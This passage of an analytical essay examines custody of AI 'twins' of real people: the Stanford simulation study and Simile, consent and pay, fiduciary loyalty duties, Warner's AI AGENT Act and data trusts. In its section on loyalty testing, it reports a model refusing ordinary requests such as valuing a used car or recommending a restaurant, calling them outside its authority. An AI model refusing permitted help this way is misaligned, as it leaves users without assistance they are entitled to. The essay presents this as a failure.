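The 85% is therefore relative to how consistent people are. The twins got about 69 answers in 100 right, compared with 27 for random guessing. Twins that knew only a person's age, race, gender and political ideology scored 0.71 on the same scale, or roughly 58 right answers in 100, so the interview added about eleven. In games with real money at stake, the interview did not significantly change the size of the twins' errors.

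When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript in a test on 100 participants, the score fell only to 0.79. A custodian with a 24-minute recording of someone talking may therefore have most of what it needs to imitate their survey answers.

The team spent more than six months working out the consent procedure with the university's ethics board. Participants learned that the twins would be for academic use only, that complete anonymity was hard to achieve, and that the models might become more powerful and infer more about them. Participants can withdraw at any time, and for 25 years the researchers will try to honour requests to remove their data. The youngest participants were 18, so this commitment ends when they are about 43. Participants received $60 for the first stage and $30 for the second, plus up to $10 from the games, which comes to about $24 an hour at typical completion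 times.

Park and colleagues planned two levels of access. Academics who signed a usage agreement could get combined results for groups of twins on fixed questions. Those who wanted to ask individual twins their own questions would need approval for a particular project, after explaining its purpose and possible harms to participants. Stanford would keep the transcripts on its own servers and log how researchers used the twins. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) reported that participants would be able to see what their twins were doing. Joon Sung Park, the lead researcher, told the institute that a twin should belong to and be controlled by the person it portrays.

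### From the university to a start-up

Park has since become chief executive of Simile, a company he founded with two of his co-authors on the study, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein. It sells simulations of how people will respond to products and decisions. In July 2026 it raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation, according to The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026). The pharmacy chain CVS Health had used 400,000 of Simile's twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile charges partly by the number of twins in a simulation.

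The Next Web also reported that Simile had interviewed 1,000 representative participants for two hours each, which sounds like the Stanford study. But in an autumn 2026 revision of their paper, Park and colleagues state that Stanford holds all the study's data and that nobody has used, or will use, the interviews or twins commercially. If so, custody of the data did not change when the researchers took their method and reputation to the company.

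The participants now depend on this separation. Four of the study's authors (Simile's three founders and Robb Willer, who holds equity) have a financial interest in the company, which could profit from more interviews, although the university and the consent terms are obstacles to that. The revision discloses these interests and notes that the original data collection predates the company.

The twins also now run on a different model. The 2024 version used GPT-4o, and the revision uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, with the same transcripts. The change required no action from participants, and the consent form had warned them about it. The researchers also trained two adapters on participants' survey answers. Someone who withdraws from the original system can have their transcript removed, which also deletes their twin. An adapter trained on many people's answers has no separate part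 for each person, so removing one person properly would probably mean retraining it.

Simile has gathered more material with the polling company Gallup. According to Marlar and Ritter's *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, about 1,000 members of Gallup's American panel gave in-depth interviews, starting in autumn 2025, for use in making twins. Gallup promises not to use simulated answers in its published population estimates or present them as human answers. These limits protect readers of polls, but Marlar and Ritter do not say whether panel members can withdraw their twins or see how clients use them.

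At Simile's scale, it is less clear whether each twin imitates one identifiable person. If the company has 1,000 long interviews and makes one twin from each, those twins could account for only one in 400 of the twins CVS used. Simile's *The Simulation Company* describes its agents as "based on real humans", which could mean that each twin imitates one person or blends many.

### Consent, pay and what remains

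| Holder | Consent | Limits on use | Payment to the subject | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The Shandong employee agreed; Li Yao learned of her clone from colleagues | Mostly the employer's choice, within data and likeness laws | No extra payment reported | The records and the twin, unless a law or contract requires deletion |
| Studio, under the 2023 union contract | Specific and in advance | The described use; other productions need new consent | Days the actor would have worked, or a negotiated fee | The finished film and usually the scan |
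| Registry | General permissions set in advance | Campaigns that fit those permissions | Whatever the licence provides | Depends on the licence |
| Stanford | Detailed, with a right to withdraw | Academic research | $90, plus a small bonus | Transcripts and twins, with removal on request for 25 years |

The actors and the Stanford participants did best on consent, and both had outside help. A union negotiated for the actors, and an ethics board spent months questioning the researchers. The Stanford participants earned little compared with what such twins are now worth commercially, but their terms rule out commercial use. Employees have the weakest position in these cases because the organisation that wants the twin also pays their wages and already has their emails.

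Joan is in a better position than most employees. The school cannot dismiss her, because she has already retired, and it needs her cooperation to record her voice. She could ask for much of what the actors got, including a written list of uses, a requirement that the school ask her again before each new use, and a fee for every year that pupils use the twin. If she asks before she hands over the letters, the school has a reason to agree.

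## Would a legal duty of loyalty resolve the holder's conflicts of interest?

A written list of uses protects Joan only against what she thinks of before she signs. She would probably not think to forbid the start-up from taking a fee from a tutoring company. The law has long dealt with gaps like this by treating lawyers, company directors and trustees as fiduciaries, people who must act in someone else's interest even on matters that nobody wrote down.

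In 2026 several scholars and a US senator proposed similar duties for companies that run AI systems. Their proposals concern assistants and agents, which advise a user or carry out tasks such as shopping, rather than AI twins. A twin's custodian might have to be loyal to both the subject and the person talking to the twin.

### What a fiduciary owes

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, sets out four duties that the developer of an AI assistant would owe its users. If Joan's start-up owed them to her, they would work roughly like this:

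- **Loyalty:** The start-up must not put its own interests, or anyone else's, ahead of Joan's. It may still make a profit, but not by having her twin recommend whichever tutoring service pays it.
- **Care:** It must make competent decisions and find out what it needs to know to make them. If the logs would show that the twin gives dangerous laboratory advice in her name, the start-up is at fault for never looking.
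- **Good faith:** It must use its powers only for purposes Joan has authorised. If its founder makes the twin stricter because he believes in strict teachers, that is a breach even if the pupils learn more and the company earns nothing from it.
- **Candour:** It must tell Joan what she needs to know to protect herself, both at the start and whenever something important changes, such as the base model.

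American agency law, which governs people who act for others, defines loyalty more specifically. As *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) summarises it, an agent may not profit personally from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal or exploit the principal's confidential information. The ban on competing would matter especially for twins, because a custodian could hire out an actor's replica for a job the actor wanted.

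A contract, by contrast, binds each side to what they agreed and otherwise leaves them free to pursue their own advantage. Some scholars think the difference is small, and treat fiduciary duties as the terms the parties would have agreed if they had bargained over everything. Lange leaves that dispute open. Under fiduciary law, a beneficiary can consent to a conflict of interest, but only after the fiduciary has explained it properly, so ticking a box under forty pages of terms would not normally be enough.

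The remedies also differ. Someone who sues over a broken contract usually has to show a loss, but a fiduciary who makes an unauthorised profit may have to hand it over even if nobody lost anything. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a family trust's solicitor used information he had gained in that role to buy shares for himself and one of the beneficiaries. Although he acted honestly and the trust also made money, the House of Lords made both men hand over their profits, minus an allowance for their work. Courts can also award compensation, undo a transaction or order a fiduciary to stop a breach.

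This would help Joan a good deal. She would only have to show that the start-up took the fee without her informed agreement, not that the tutoring recommendation damaged her reputation, which she would struggle to prove.

### The dispute over information fiduciaries

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2016 that companies holding large amounts of personal data should be "information fiduciaries". People reveal a great deal to Google or Facebook and cannot see what happens to it, so they depend on the company's discretion as they would on a doctor's. The duty Balkin proposed was lighter than a doctor's. Companies could keep selling targeted advertising but could not use what they knew to manipulate or betray their users.

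Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that a company like Facebook could not honestly serve both its users and its shareholders. Its directors already owed duties to shareholders, who profit when users spend more time on the site and reveal more about themselves. Few doctors earn most of their income by selling advertisers access to their patients, though they may be tempted to overtreat them. Khan and Pozen also doubted that anyone could enforce such a duty across billions of users, and feared it would distract legislators from stronger measures.

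Balkin answered that directors must obey the law even when doing so costs shareholders money, so they would not wrong shareholders by complying with a statute that required loyalty to users. In *Designing Loyalty*, an August brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) make a similar point about healthcare and finance, where duties to patients and clients coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. This answers the legal objection, but a company that earns more from disloyalty still has a commercial reason to do as little as the law allows.

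Lange's account of conflicts supports Khan and Pozen more than its defence of fiduciary duties might suggest. A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if possible. Otherwise it must keep the conflict from affecting its judgment or, failing that, stop the activity. A financial firm can separate an adviser's commission from the advice, at least in principle. With a commercial assistant, Lange argues, the measure of how long users stay is closely tied to what the company trains the model to do, and the two are hard to separate with current methods. Lange proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant's behaviour, with independent reviewers checking the results. If those measures don't work, the company has to give up the conflicted practice, which for some companies would mean changing their business model.

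The objection is weaker against a custodian with a simpler business. A company that charged Joan's school a fixed annual fee would have much less to gain from keeping pupils talking than Forever Voices, which charged CarynAI's fans by the minute.

### How a company would come to owe the duty

In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks offers another explanation for why Balkin's proposal failed. A social network has no defined purpose, and its users don't entrust it with a particular task as a client does a lawyer. AI systems sold as advisers, therapists or companions do invite that kind of trust. Marks would have courts look at how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself in conversation and how people actually rely on it. The system's own words could help create the duty, which would fall on the company that deployed the system. The company could not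 disclaim the duty in its standard terms of service.

This reasoning fits a twin well, because people trust it on the strength of the trust a real person has earned. If a worried pupil heard Joan's voice say "you can tell me anything", a court that followed Marks might find that the start-up owed the pupil confidentiality, regardless of the small print. Lange similarly bases the duty on an undertaking to act for someone, which a company can give through a product's design. Uare.ai's slogan about control seems to be useful evidence for a subject making such a claim.

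Genasci Smith and colleagues think the common law, which judges develop case by case, is unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty. An agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent, and users do not control the companies that build their assistants. The software cannot be the agent either, because the law treats it as a tool and it has no money to pay damages. Marks, by contrast, thinks courts can start imposing the duty now, without new legislation.

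The Stanford brief and Marks disagree less than they seem to, because the brief is mainly about agency, while Marks relies on the courts' power to recognise other fiduciary relationships from their facts. A sympathetic judge could probably recognise one in a strong case. But the ruling would come years after the harm, and the next custodian wouldn't know whether its own product was similar enough for the ruling to apply. With a statute, companies would at least know their duties in advance.

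The brief therefore asks Congress for a statute with at least four obligations:

1. Companies should disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent's decisions, such as referral fees.
2. They should not let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
3. They should use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else, such as training a model.
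4. For certain high-stakes actions, they should get the user's express agreement before the agent acts.

The scope of the duty is modelled on ERISA, the American pension law of 1974, under which an organisation is a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. An employer can owe loyalty to its workers when it manages their pension fund, but not when it decides whether to offer a pension. By analogy, Joan's start-up would be a fiduciary when it edited her instructions but not when it set its prices. Genasci Smith and colleagues would begin with sectors that already have such duties, like healthcare and finance, so the duty would not cover a chemistry teacher's twin at first.

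A company can also accept the duty voluntarily. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, Greenwood (2026) recommends contracts that define loyal behaviour specifically enough to test. Law firms' software suppliers often accept a limited version of the duty already, because lawyers need confidential intermediaries to keep their clients' communications privileged. Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted duties of loyalty. But a company that builds a product on one of these models can promise more than the model's maker does, and Joan's start-up could do so now if the school insisted.

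### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is the bill closest to these ideas. Warner published a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) presents it as part of a larger package. The Stanford brief still called it a discussion draft in August, but U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) shows that by then it had become S. 5051, with Warner as its only sponsor, and gone to the Senate Commerce Committee. Like the NO FAKES Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

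The bill is largely about competition. Platforms with more than 50 million American users would have to let consumers use an AI agent of their choice to shop, post or change settings. In return, the agent would have to be loyal to the user. The June text, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would forbid an agent to benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The agent could not use the user's data for advertising, profiling or sale, and it would have to keep real-time records that the user could see. No contract or form of consent could waive these duties.

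The draft would also let an agent pass on its authority only with the user's specific and revocable permission, and only to someone bound by the same duties. A similar rule for twins would have helped in the sales and bankruptcies described earlier, because a buyer could not have operated the twin without accepting the old custodian's obligations.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the duties to push providers from advertising towards subscriptions or flat fees. It also notes that the bill does not specify who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands an instruction or someone tricks it into an unauthorised purchase.

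Few twins would fall under the Act. Joan's twin would not, because it answers pupils on a school website. A twin that used the new interfaces to answer an Instagram creator's followers probably would, because the draft covers software that manages a person's online interactions on a large platform. A creator who ran such a twin for herself would count as its provider and have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator. But she would also be the "user" to whom the twin owed loyalty, so the followers who talk to it would get none of these protections from it.

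### An adviser's twin

The person who delegates a task to an ordinary assistant usually also relies on the answer, but with a twin these are often different people. The Warner and Stanford proposals base the duty of loyalty on delegation, which would mostly protect the subject, while Marks and Lange base it largely on reliance, which would often protect the people who talk to the twin. A legislature that combined these approaches could require the custodian to be loyal to both.

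Suppose a company hosts an AI twin of Ruth Calder, an invented financial adviser in Ohio, and the twin answers her 400 clients' questions in her voice at any hour. One fund pays Ruth a 5% commission and charges investors 1.2% a year, while a similar fund pays her nothing and charges 0.2%. If a client puts $100,000 into the first fund, Ruth earns $5,000 and the client pays about $1,000 a year more than in the second. The host takes a tenth of any commission the twin brings in, so it earns $500 from this sale.

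Suppose the host secretly changes the twin's instructions so that it recommends the expensive fund more often than Ruth would. A duty of loyalty easily covers this, because the host has betrayed both Ruth and the client for $500. Joan's tutoring service is the same kind of case. The duty helps much less when Ruth and her client want different things.

| Situation | Loyalty to Ruth | Loyalty to the client |
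|---|---|---|
| The client asks which fund to buy | Recommend the one she sells | Recommend the cheaper one |
| The client mentions plans to move to another adviser | Tell Ruth | Keep it confidential |
| The client asks whether Ruth's advice last year was a mistake | Avoid admissions that could be used against her | Answer honestly |
| Ruth wants the twin switched off today | Switch it off | Keep it running until the client has the answers needed for a decision due tomorrow |

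Existing law settles part of this. American advisers and brokers must already act in a retail client's best interest when they recommend an investment. Kolt notes that agents only have to follow lawful instructions, so the host could not excuse a bad recommendation by citing its loyalty to Ruth. The law helps less when the subject owes the audience very little. An influencer may promote a mediocre face cream as long as she discloses that the brand is paying her. If the host owed her followers full loyalty, her twin would have to be more honest about the cream than she is, and would say things in her voice that she never would.

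The case of the client who plans to leave is harder to resolve. The host cannot both pass on information that matters to the principal, as an agent normally must, and keep it secret, as a confidential adviser must. Agency law allows one agent to serve two principals if both know about and agree to the arrangement, but Kolt describes how complicated and ambiguous such relationships become even among humans. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work and does not discuss conflicts between a user and a subject.

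A fixed order of priority between Ruth and the client would be simple, but neither order works well. If Ruth always comes first, the twin becomes a salesperson whom clients mistake for a trusted adviser. If the client always comes first, anyone with a grievance can question the twin until it produces something that sounds like a confession, and sensible people will refuse to have twins made.

It would be better to divide priority by subject. Ruth would decide what the twin may say in her name, which topics it covers and when it stops running. The client would come first on the quality of the twin's advice and on keeping what the client tells it confidential. If the twin could not answer without betraying one of them, it would decline and refer the client to Ruth or another adviser. Ruth would have to accept at the start that she will not learn which clients plan to leave. This is a disadvantage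 for her, but she would face the same one with a human receptionist who promised clients confidentiality.

**Disclosure** is a less demanding remedy. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, suggests that a chatbot could state a specific conflict at the top of its message, and refuse to answer if the conflict is serious enough. Ruth's twin would have to mention the host's $500 as well as her $5,000, since a client who hears "I earn a commission" in Ruth's voice will think only of Ruth. But a warning doesn't remove the conflict, and Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that a consumer needs time, skill and a real alternative to make use of it. Some evidence also suggests that disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were too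 high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The advisers were humans helping strangers value coins, so the result may not carry over to a twin, but it is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

With **separate custodians**, no single company would have divided loyalties. Ruth's host would serve Ruth, and another firm would keep the clients' conversations, check the advice and owe its loyalty to the clients, much as a buyer and a seller have different lawyers. The client's side could even be an AI agent of the kind Warner has in mind, which would question the twin and compare its answer with other funds. But the client's firm would need to see the twin's instructions, which Ruth's host would probably call confidential. Someone would also have to pay the second firm, and if Ruth did, the firm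 would have a reason to go easy on her. The arrangement could make sense for a client investing $100,000, but probably not for a fifteen-year-old with a question about titration.

### Breaches that nobody notices

A duty of loyalty does little to protect clients if nobody discovers the breach. The client sees the fund that the twin recommended but not the cheaper one it left out. Ruth might notice a strange answer if she read every conversation, but she has a twin so that she doesn't have to. The losses can also be too small to sue over. If the host steers all 400 clients to a savings account that costs each of them $40 a year, together they lose $16,000 a year, but no client will hire a lawyer over $40. Many consumer contracts also stop customers from bringing a claim together.

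Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that private lawsuits would not be enough even if Congress allowed them. They want companies to report serious incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions and financial damage. Self-reporting would work better for accidents than for deliberate steering, which a company has a strong incentive to hide.

Warner's draft relies on the FTC too, and it would count each affected user as a separate violation. The maximum penalty for breaking an FTC rule was $53,088 per violation in 2025, so 400 clients could in theory expose the host to more than $21 million in penalties over a $16,000 scheme. Courts rarely impose penalties close to such totals, but even a small fraction would make the scheme unprofitable if the host expected to be caught. However, the agent's violations count against its provider only if they form a "pattern or practice", which someone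 would have to find in the records.

Auditors could ask Ruth's twin the same question several hundred times, switching which fund pays the commission, and check whether the twin favors whichever fund is paying. They would also have to compare the instructions the host shows them with those it actually runs. Kolt warns that ordinary monitoring may not keep up with AI agents, whose decisions are hard to interpret and happen very quickly. Repeating the question this way avoids part of this problem because it tests what the twin does without requiring anyone to explain why.

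The choice of auditor matters as well. Lange wants reviewers who have no commercial tie to the developer, can access its training data and monitoring systems, and have the power to publish. Warner's draft is less strict. It would bar a certifier from being owned by a provider or getting most of its revenue from any single one, but the certifier could still get all of its revenue from four or five of them. The certifier's approval would create a presumption that the provider had complied, which the FTC would have to overcome.

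Lange acknowledges that requiring a company to detect harm also gives it more power over the users it is protecting, because it has to watch them more closely. In Joan's case, the auditors would be reading teenagers' conversations.

### Testing a model for loyalty

Greenwood has tried to measure loyal behaviour directly. Greenwood gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a contract listing its duties and a file describing what the user had authorised. The model answered 47 invented requests, 40 from consumers and 7 from businesses. Simple rules checked for particular behaviours, such as asking for confirmation, and a larger model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer matched what a loyal agent should do.

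| Check in the April 2026 run | Scenarios where it applied | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgment, consumer requests | 40 | 33 |
| Overall judgment, business requests | 7 | 7 |
| Offering a chance to confirm | 47 | 47 |
| Respecting a website's rules for AI systems | 4 | 4 |
| Ignoring or disclosing a commission | 3 | 3 |
| Putting the law before company policy | 3 | 3 |
| Dealing fairly with another party's fiduciary | 1 | 1 |

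Greenwood attributes all seven failures to excessive caution. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the model replied that valuations were outside its authority. It refused to recommend a restaurant for the same reason. A twin that behaved like this would avoid most accusations of disloyalty, but it would not be useful.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The Honda answer passed the confirmation check because there was no purchase to confirm, so 47 out of 47 overstates how often the model faced a real test. Only three scenarios tested a conflict of interest, and a model that behaved disloyally half the time would still pass all three one time in eight. Greenwood acknowledges the small numbers and lists other limits. The scenarios were hand-picked, nobody measured how much the judge's scores vary between runs, and the tests did not cover long conversations or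 deliberate attempts to corrupt the agent. Newer models may do better or worse.

One of the failures shows a problem that a better model would not solve. A user asked which project management tool to sign up for, and the expected answer disclosed a referral commission. But the request did not mention a commission, and the check for conflicts found no sign of a conflict. A model can disclose only the payments it knows about, and the custodian decides what to tell it. The evaluation therefore tests whether a model will follow instructions to be loyal. Joan and Ruth also need to know whether the company will give it those instructions.

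The scenario with another party's fiduciary came closest to Ruth's problem, but it had a separate agent on each side of a negotiation. None of the 47 scenarios required one agent to serve two people with conflicting interests, which Ruth's twin would have to do whenever a client asked where to put their savings.

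## Could an independent trustee hold the model?

Joan would have less reason to fear secret changes to her twin's instructions if the start-up needed someone else's permission to make them. She could give this veto to a trustee, a person or firm that earns nothing from what the twin recommends. The duty of loyalty would then fall on someone with little reason to break it. The evidence on trustees comes from pooled datasets about cyclists, patients and singers, not from AI twins. The closest case is the singers, whose recordings two artists used to train voice models.

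### How a trust works

English courts developed the trust over several centuries, mainly for land and money. If Joan used one for her twin, it would work like this:

1. Joan is the settlor, the person who creates the trust. She transfers some property to a trustee and signs a deed that sets out the terms.
2. The trustee becomes the legal owner. It can sign contracts, sue people and refuse requests in its own name, but it must keep the trust property separate from its own.
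3. The deed names one or more beneficiaries, and the trustee must use the property for their benefit. Joan can name herself.
4. The trustee is a fiduciary for the beneficiaries and has to account to them for what it does. It may take a fee only if the deed or the law allows one.
5. If the trustee breaks these duties, a beneficiary can go to court. As well as granting the usual remedies against a fiduciary, the judge can appoint a replacement.

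A trust would protect Joan in two ways that a contract might not. If a trustee goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot take what it holds in trust, and American bankruptcy law has a similar rule. From the start, a trustee also has the kind of duty that Judge Walsh felt unable to add to the 23andMe sale, and courts are used to enforcing it.

The other situation is a sale. If a trustee wrongly transfers trust property, the beneficiary can usually recover it, unless the new owner paid for it and had no reason to suspect the transfer was wrongful. But a contract normally binds only the people who made it, so Joan might have no claim against a company that bought her twin from the start-up.

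### Delacroix and Lawrence's proposal

The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed "bottom-up" data trusts in 2019 with much larger groups in mind. They argued that data protection law gives people rights that are hard to use, and that one person's request changes little. A social network can do without one customer who asks it to erase all their data, but it would have to negotiate if 100,000 customers threatened to make the same request through one representative.

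Under Delacroix and Lawrence's proposal, people would pool their data rights in a trust, and a trustee would use those rights on their behalf. The trustee would owe the members undivided loyalty. It would agree terms with companies and researchers, and could withdraw the data from anyone who broke them. Delacroix and Lawrence wanted many trusts with different aims, so that people could choose one that supported medical research, for example, or one that shared very little, and could switch later. They called the trusts "bottom-up" because the people whom the data describes would choose the terms, instead of accepting whatever a platform or government offered.

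### What the trustee would own

A trust needs property, and English courts have been reluctant to treat information as property. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a court held that a student who got an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it.

The same problem arose in the first British trials of data trusts, which the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit, ran in 2019. Its lawyers thought trust law "inappropriate", largely because data could not be trust property, according to *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (Aapti Institute and ODI, 2021). Ben McFarlane, a law professor at Oxford, replied that people's rights over data might be trust property even if the data was not. *The basics of private and public data trusts* (Lau, Penner and Wong, 2019) called the traditional trust "a perfectly sensible vehicle for the management of data".

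McFarlane's answer works only if people can transfer their data rights to someone else. The Data Trusts Initiative (2021), a research programme that develops Delacroix and Lawrence's idea, listed whether they can as an open question under the GDPR. In a comment on draft EU law, the programme also pointed out that a trustee could instead use the rights as the person's agent, without any transfer (Data Trusts Initiative, 2021). But the rights would then stay outside the trust, which would still need some other property to hold.

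The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) bases its version of data trusts on UK trust law, but presents them as one option alongside cooperatives, companies and contracts. Porcaro's *In Trust, Data* (2021) discusses cases where data may be trust property but avoids the term "data trust". Porcaro complains that the term has become "a catch-all brand for new data relationships", some of which have nothing to do with trust law.

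Porcaro is more interested in a data licence that would let beneficiaries "claw back unauthorized data derivatives". An adapter is a good example. If the start-up held Joan's letters on such terms and secretly used them to train a twin for another school, she could claim the second twin as well as damages. But she would first have to find it and show that it came from her letters.

Joan's twin has several parts, and English law treats them differently:

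| Part | Could a trustee own it? | What the trustee could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper letters, and the disk that stores the files | Yes | Keep them or lend them, but not control other copies |
| Copyright in the letters | Yes, if Joan owns it | License copying and sue people who copy without permission |
| Performers' rights in recordings | Partly | Control copies of the recordings |
| Joan's rights under a contract with the start-up | Usually | Enforce promises, such as one to delete the files |
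| Data protection rights | Disputed | Request access or deletion, at least as her agent |
| The information in the letters | Probably not | Rely on confidentiality or contract instead |
| The adapter | Unsettled | Control it through the other rights |

British law gives performers' rights to people who perform music or drama, or who read a literary work aloud. Joan probably qualifies when she reads her lesson notes into a microphone, but may not when she chats to an interviewer. These rights cover recordings of a performance, so they would not cover new speech from a voice model that merely sounds like her.

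The UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that a digital thing can be property even if it fits neither of the two traditional legal categories, but it leaves the courts to decide which digital things qualify. A bitcoin is a strong candidate because only one person can spend it, while an adapter is a weaker one because anyone with access can copy it without affecting the original.

Offshore governments have noticed the uncertainty, and Jersey's put off legislating on data trusts while it waited for that Act and for advice from its own Law Commission. The Isle of Man has instead chosen to use foundations, which resemble companies without shareholders. In May 2026 it completed a law that lets a foundation hold data as a legally recognised asset, as reported in Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man Data Asset Foundations legislation receives Royal Assent*. *Isle of Man launches first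 data asset law framework* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the register and detailed regulations were still being prepared then. Such a foundation might one day suit a twin, but it would need rules for a model that imitates a living person.

Joan could put her copyright and contract rights into the trust, together with a disk containing the twin's files, without waiting for a court to classify the adapter. The start-up would then need the trustee's licence to keep using her letters. This would work less well if the school owned the copyright in her lesson notes, or if the start-up had already sold a copy to someone who never signed anything.

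### Six pilots without a trust

The ODI's three pilots studied whether a data trust would help. They ran until 31 March 2019, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that worked on them. One considered how conservation groups could share data to fight the illegal wildlife trade, and another looked at food waste. In the third, the Royal Borough of Greenwich and the Greater London Authority explored sharing data on energy use, parking spaces and charging bays for electric cars. Pinsent Masons reported a call for funding to continue the wildlife pilot. The lawyers' advice leaned against using trust law.

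The Data Trusts Initiative backed three more projects in 2022. Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, planned a trust for its residents' data. Born in Scotland planned one for research on children and their families. The General Practice project was meant to explore whether a trust might reassure patients who did not want to share their family doctor's records. The government had recently postponed a plan to collect such records from 55 million people after many patients objected.

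None of the six appears to have put data into a legally valid trust by the end of March 2023. That month, Digital Jersey's *Jersey Data Trusts* (2023) described the island's own pilot as the first data trust to use one, and claimed that earlier data trusts had used contracts or companies. Digital Jersey promotes the island's technology industry, so it had a reason to say the pilot was the first, but the claim fits what Aapti Institute and the ODI had found two years earlier.

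Their survey had 45 responses, from 22 practitioners and 23 experts, nearly three-quarters of them working in Europe. About two-thirds of the practitioners considered their projects data trusts. The survey asked each practitioner which of six data trust functions their project performed, from pooling data to binding trustees with fiduciary duties.

Seven survey respondents claimed to meet all six parts of the definition of a data trust. Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute then checked them. One had given no name, two were not yet active, two made technology for other people's data trusts, and one preferred not to call itself a data trust. That left Worker Info Exchange, which helps gig workers get their data from the companies they work for. The researchers could not establish that it had trustees with fiduciary duties, and Worker Info Exchange agreed that it did not meet the definition.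 Only one respondent in the whole survey mentioned looking into trust law.

The survey was small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and social media, so it cannot show how common data trusts were worldwide. But the people they recruited were the most likely to run a data trust or know of one. Some of the experts were growing impatient and called the idea "somewhat of a fantasy".

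### Five hundred cyclists in Jersey

Jersey's LifeCycle project used a real trust. The pilot equipped 500 cyclists with smart bike lights that monitored their surroundings up to 800 times a second and detected braking, swerving, collisions and rough roads, according to Digital Jersey's *LifeCycle data trust*. Local organisations could apply to see the combined, anonymous results.

The trustee was LifeCycle (Trustee) Ltd, a company created for that role and run by a regulated trust company. The trustee decided who could use the data. A second regulated firm served as enforcer, with a duty to make sure the trustee pursued the trust's stated purposes.

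LifeCycle needed an enforcer because it was a purpose trust. In the trust described above, beneficiaries can take a disloyal trustee to court, but a purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries, so someone else has to do this. The cyclists had supplied the data, but the trustee's duty was to the purposes in the deed, which happened to suit people who wanted safer roads. But if a trust held Joan's twin for the purpose of teaching chemistry, the trustee might have to keep the twin running after she had come to dislike it, unless the deed gave her a veto.

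English law allows few purpose trusts that are not charitable. Education can be a charitable purpose, so Joan could perhaps create a charity to run her twin if enough of the public benefited. She would give up even more control, because the charity would exist to serve pupils.

Digital Jersey now describes LifeCycle in the past tense. It says the findings could help improve cycling on the island, but gives no example of a road that changed because of them. The pilot shows that a professional trustee can hold a live dataset and handle requests for it, but it did little to test the trustee's loyalty, since nobody had much to gain from misusing anonymous records of potholes.

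The Roberta Trust, announced in Digital Jersey's *Jersey continues to break new ground through innovative data trust concept* (2025), may be a harder test. Researchers in Southampton planned to use it to collect non-clinical data on recurrent pregnancy loss. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told the BBC that Jersey's laws were "softer" than the UK's and easier to apply (*AI data experiment helping miscarriage research*). Softer laws make a trust easier to set up, but people who contribute such intimate data may prefer stricter ones.

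### Fifteen choirs and a data steward

The Serpentine, an art gallery in London, ran the closest trial to custody of an AI twin. In a 2024 report, it recommended that cultural organisations experiment with data trusts, and it planned to test the idea with choirs (The Art Newspaper, 2024). The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, who had earlier made Holly+, a model of Herndon's voice, wrote a songbook and recorded 15 community choirs around the UK singing it. They then worked with engineers to train choral voice models for an exhibition, *The Call*, which opened in October 2024.

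These models imitated choirs rather than identifiable people, but the recording team gave eight soloists in each choir their own microphones. Anyone with the complete recordings would therefore have the raw material for about 120 individual voice models, so the question of custody is much the same as in Joan's case.

Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2024), in *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice*, describe how the Serpentine set up a "trusted data intermediary" to try to give the singers a say. This was a team of the gallery's curators, legal experts and an independent data steward, Jennifer Ding. She was the choirs' main contact and held open meetings on Zoom to explain how developers would train the models and to find out which decisions the singers cared about. Some singers found it "dehumanising" to call their singing "data", though others found it exciting.

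A later survey received more than 100 responses. 4% of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst making a model for the exhibition, but over 25% were uncomfortable with other people later using the recordings to train one. Over 92% wanted their choir to be credited, and 34% wanted to be credited individually.

Ding and colleagues conclude that openness about how developers use data can reduce distrust, but the survey does not establish this because the two cases differed in several ways. The singers had met Herndon and Dryhurst, knew the exhibition's purpose and had already recorded the songs, whereas nobody could tell them who the later users would be. The survey also presumably leaves out people who had refused to take part. The gap between the two cases does show that many singers cared about who used their voices, which a single yes or no at the start would not have revealed.

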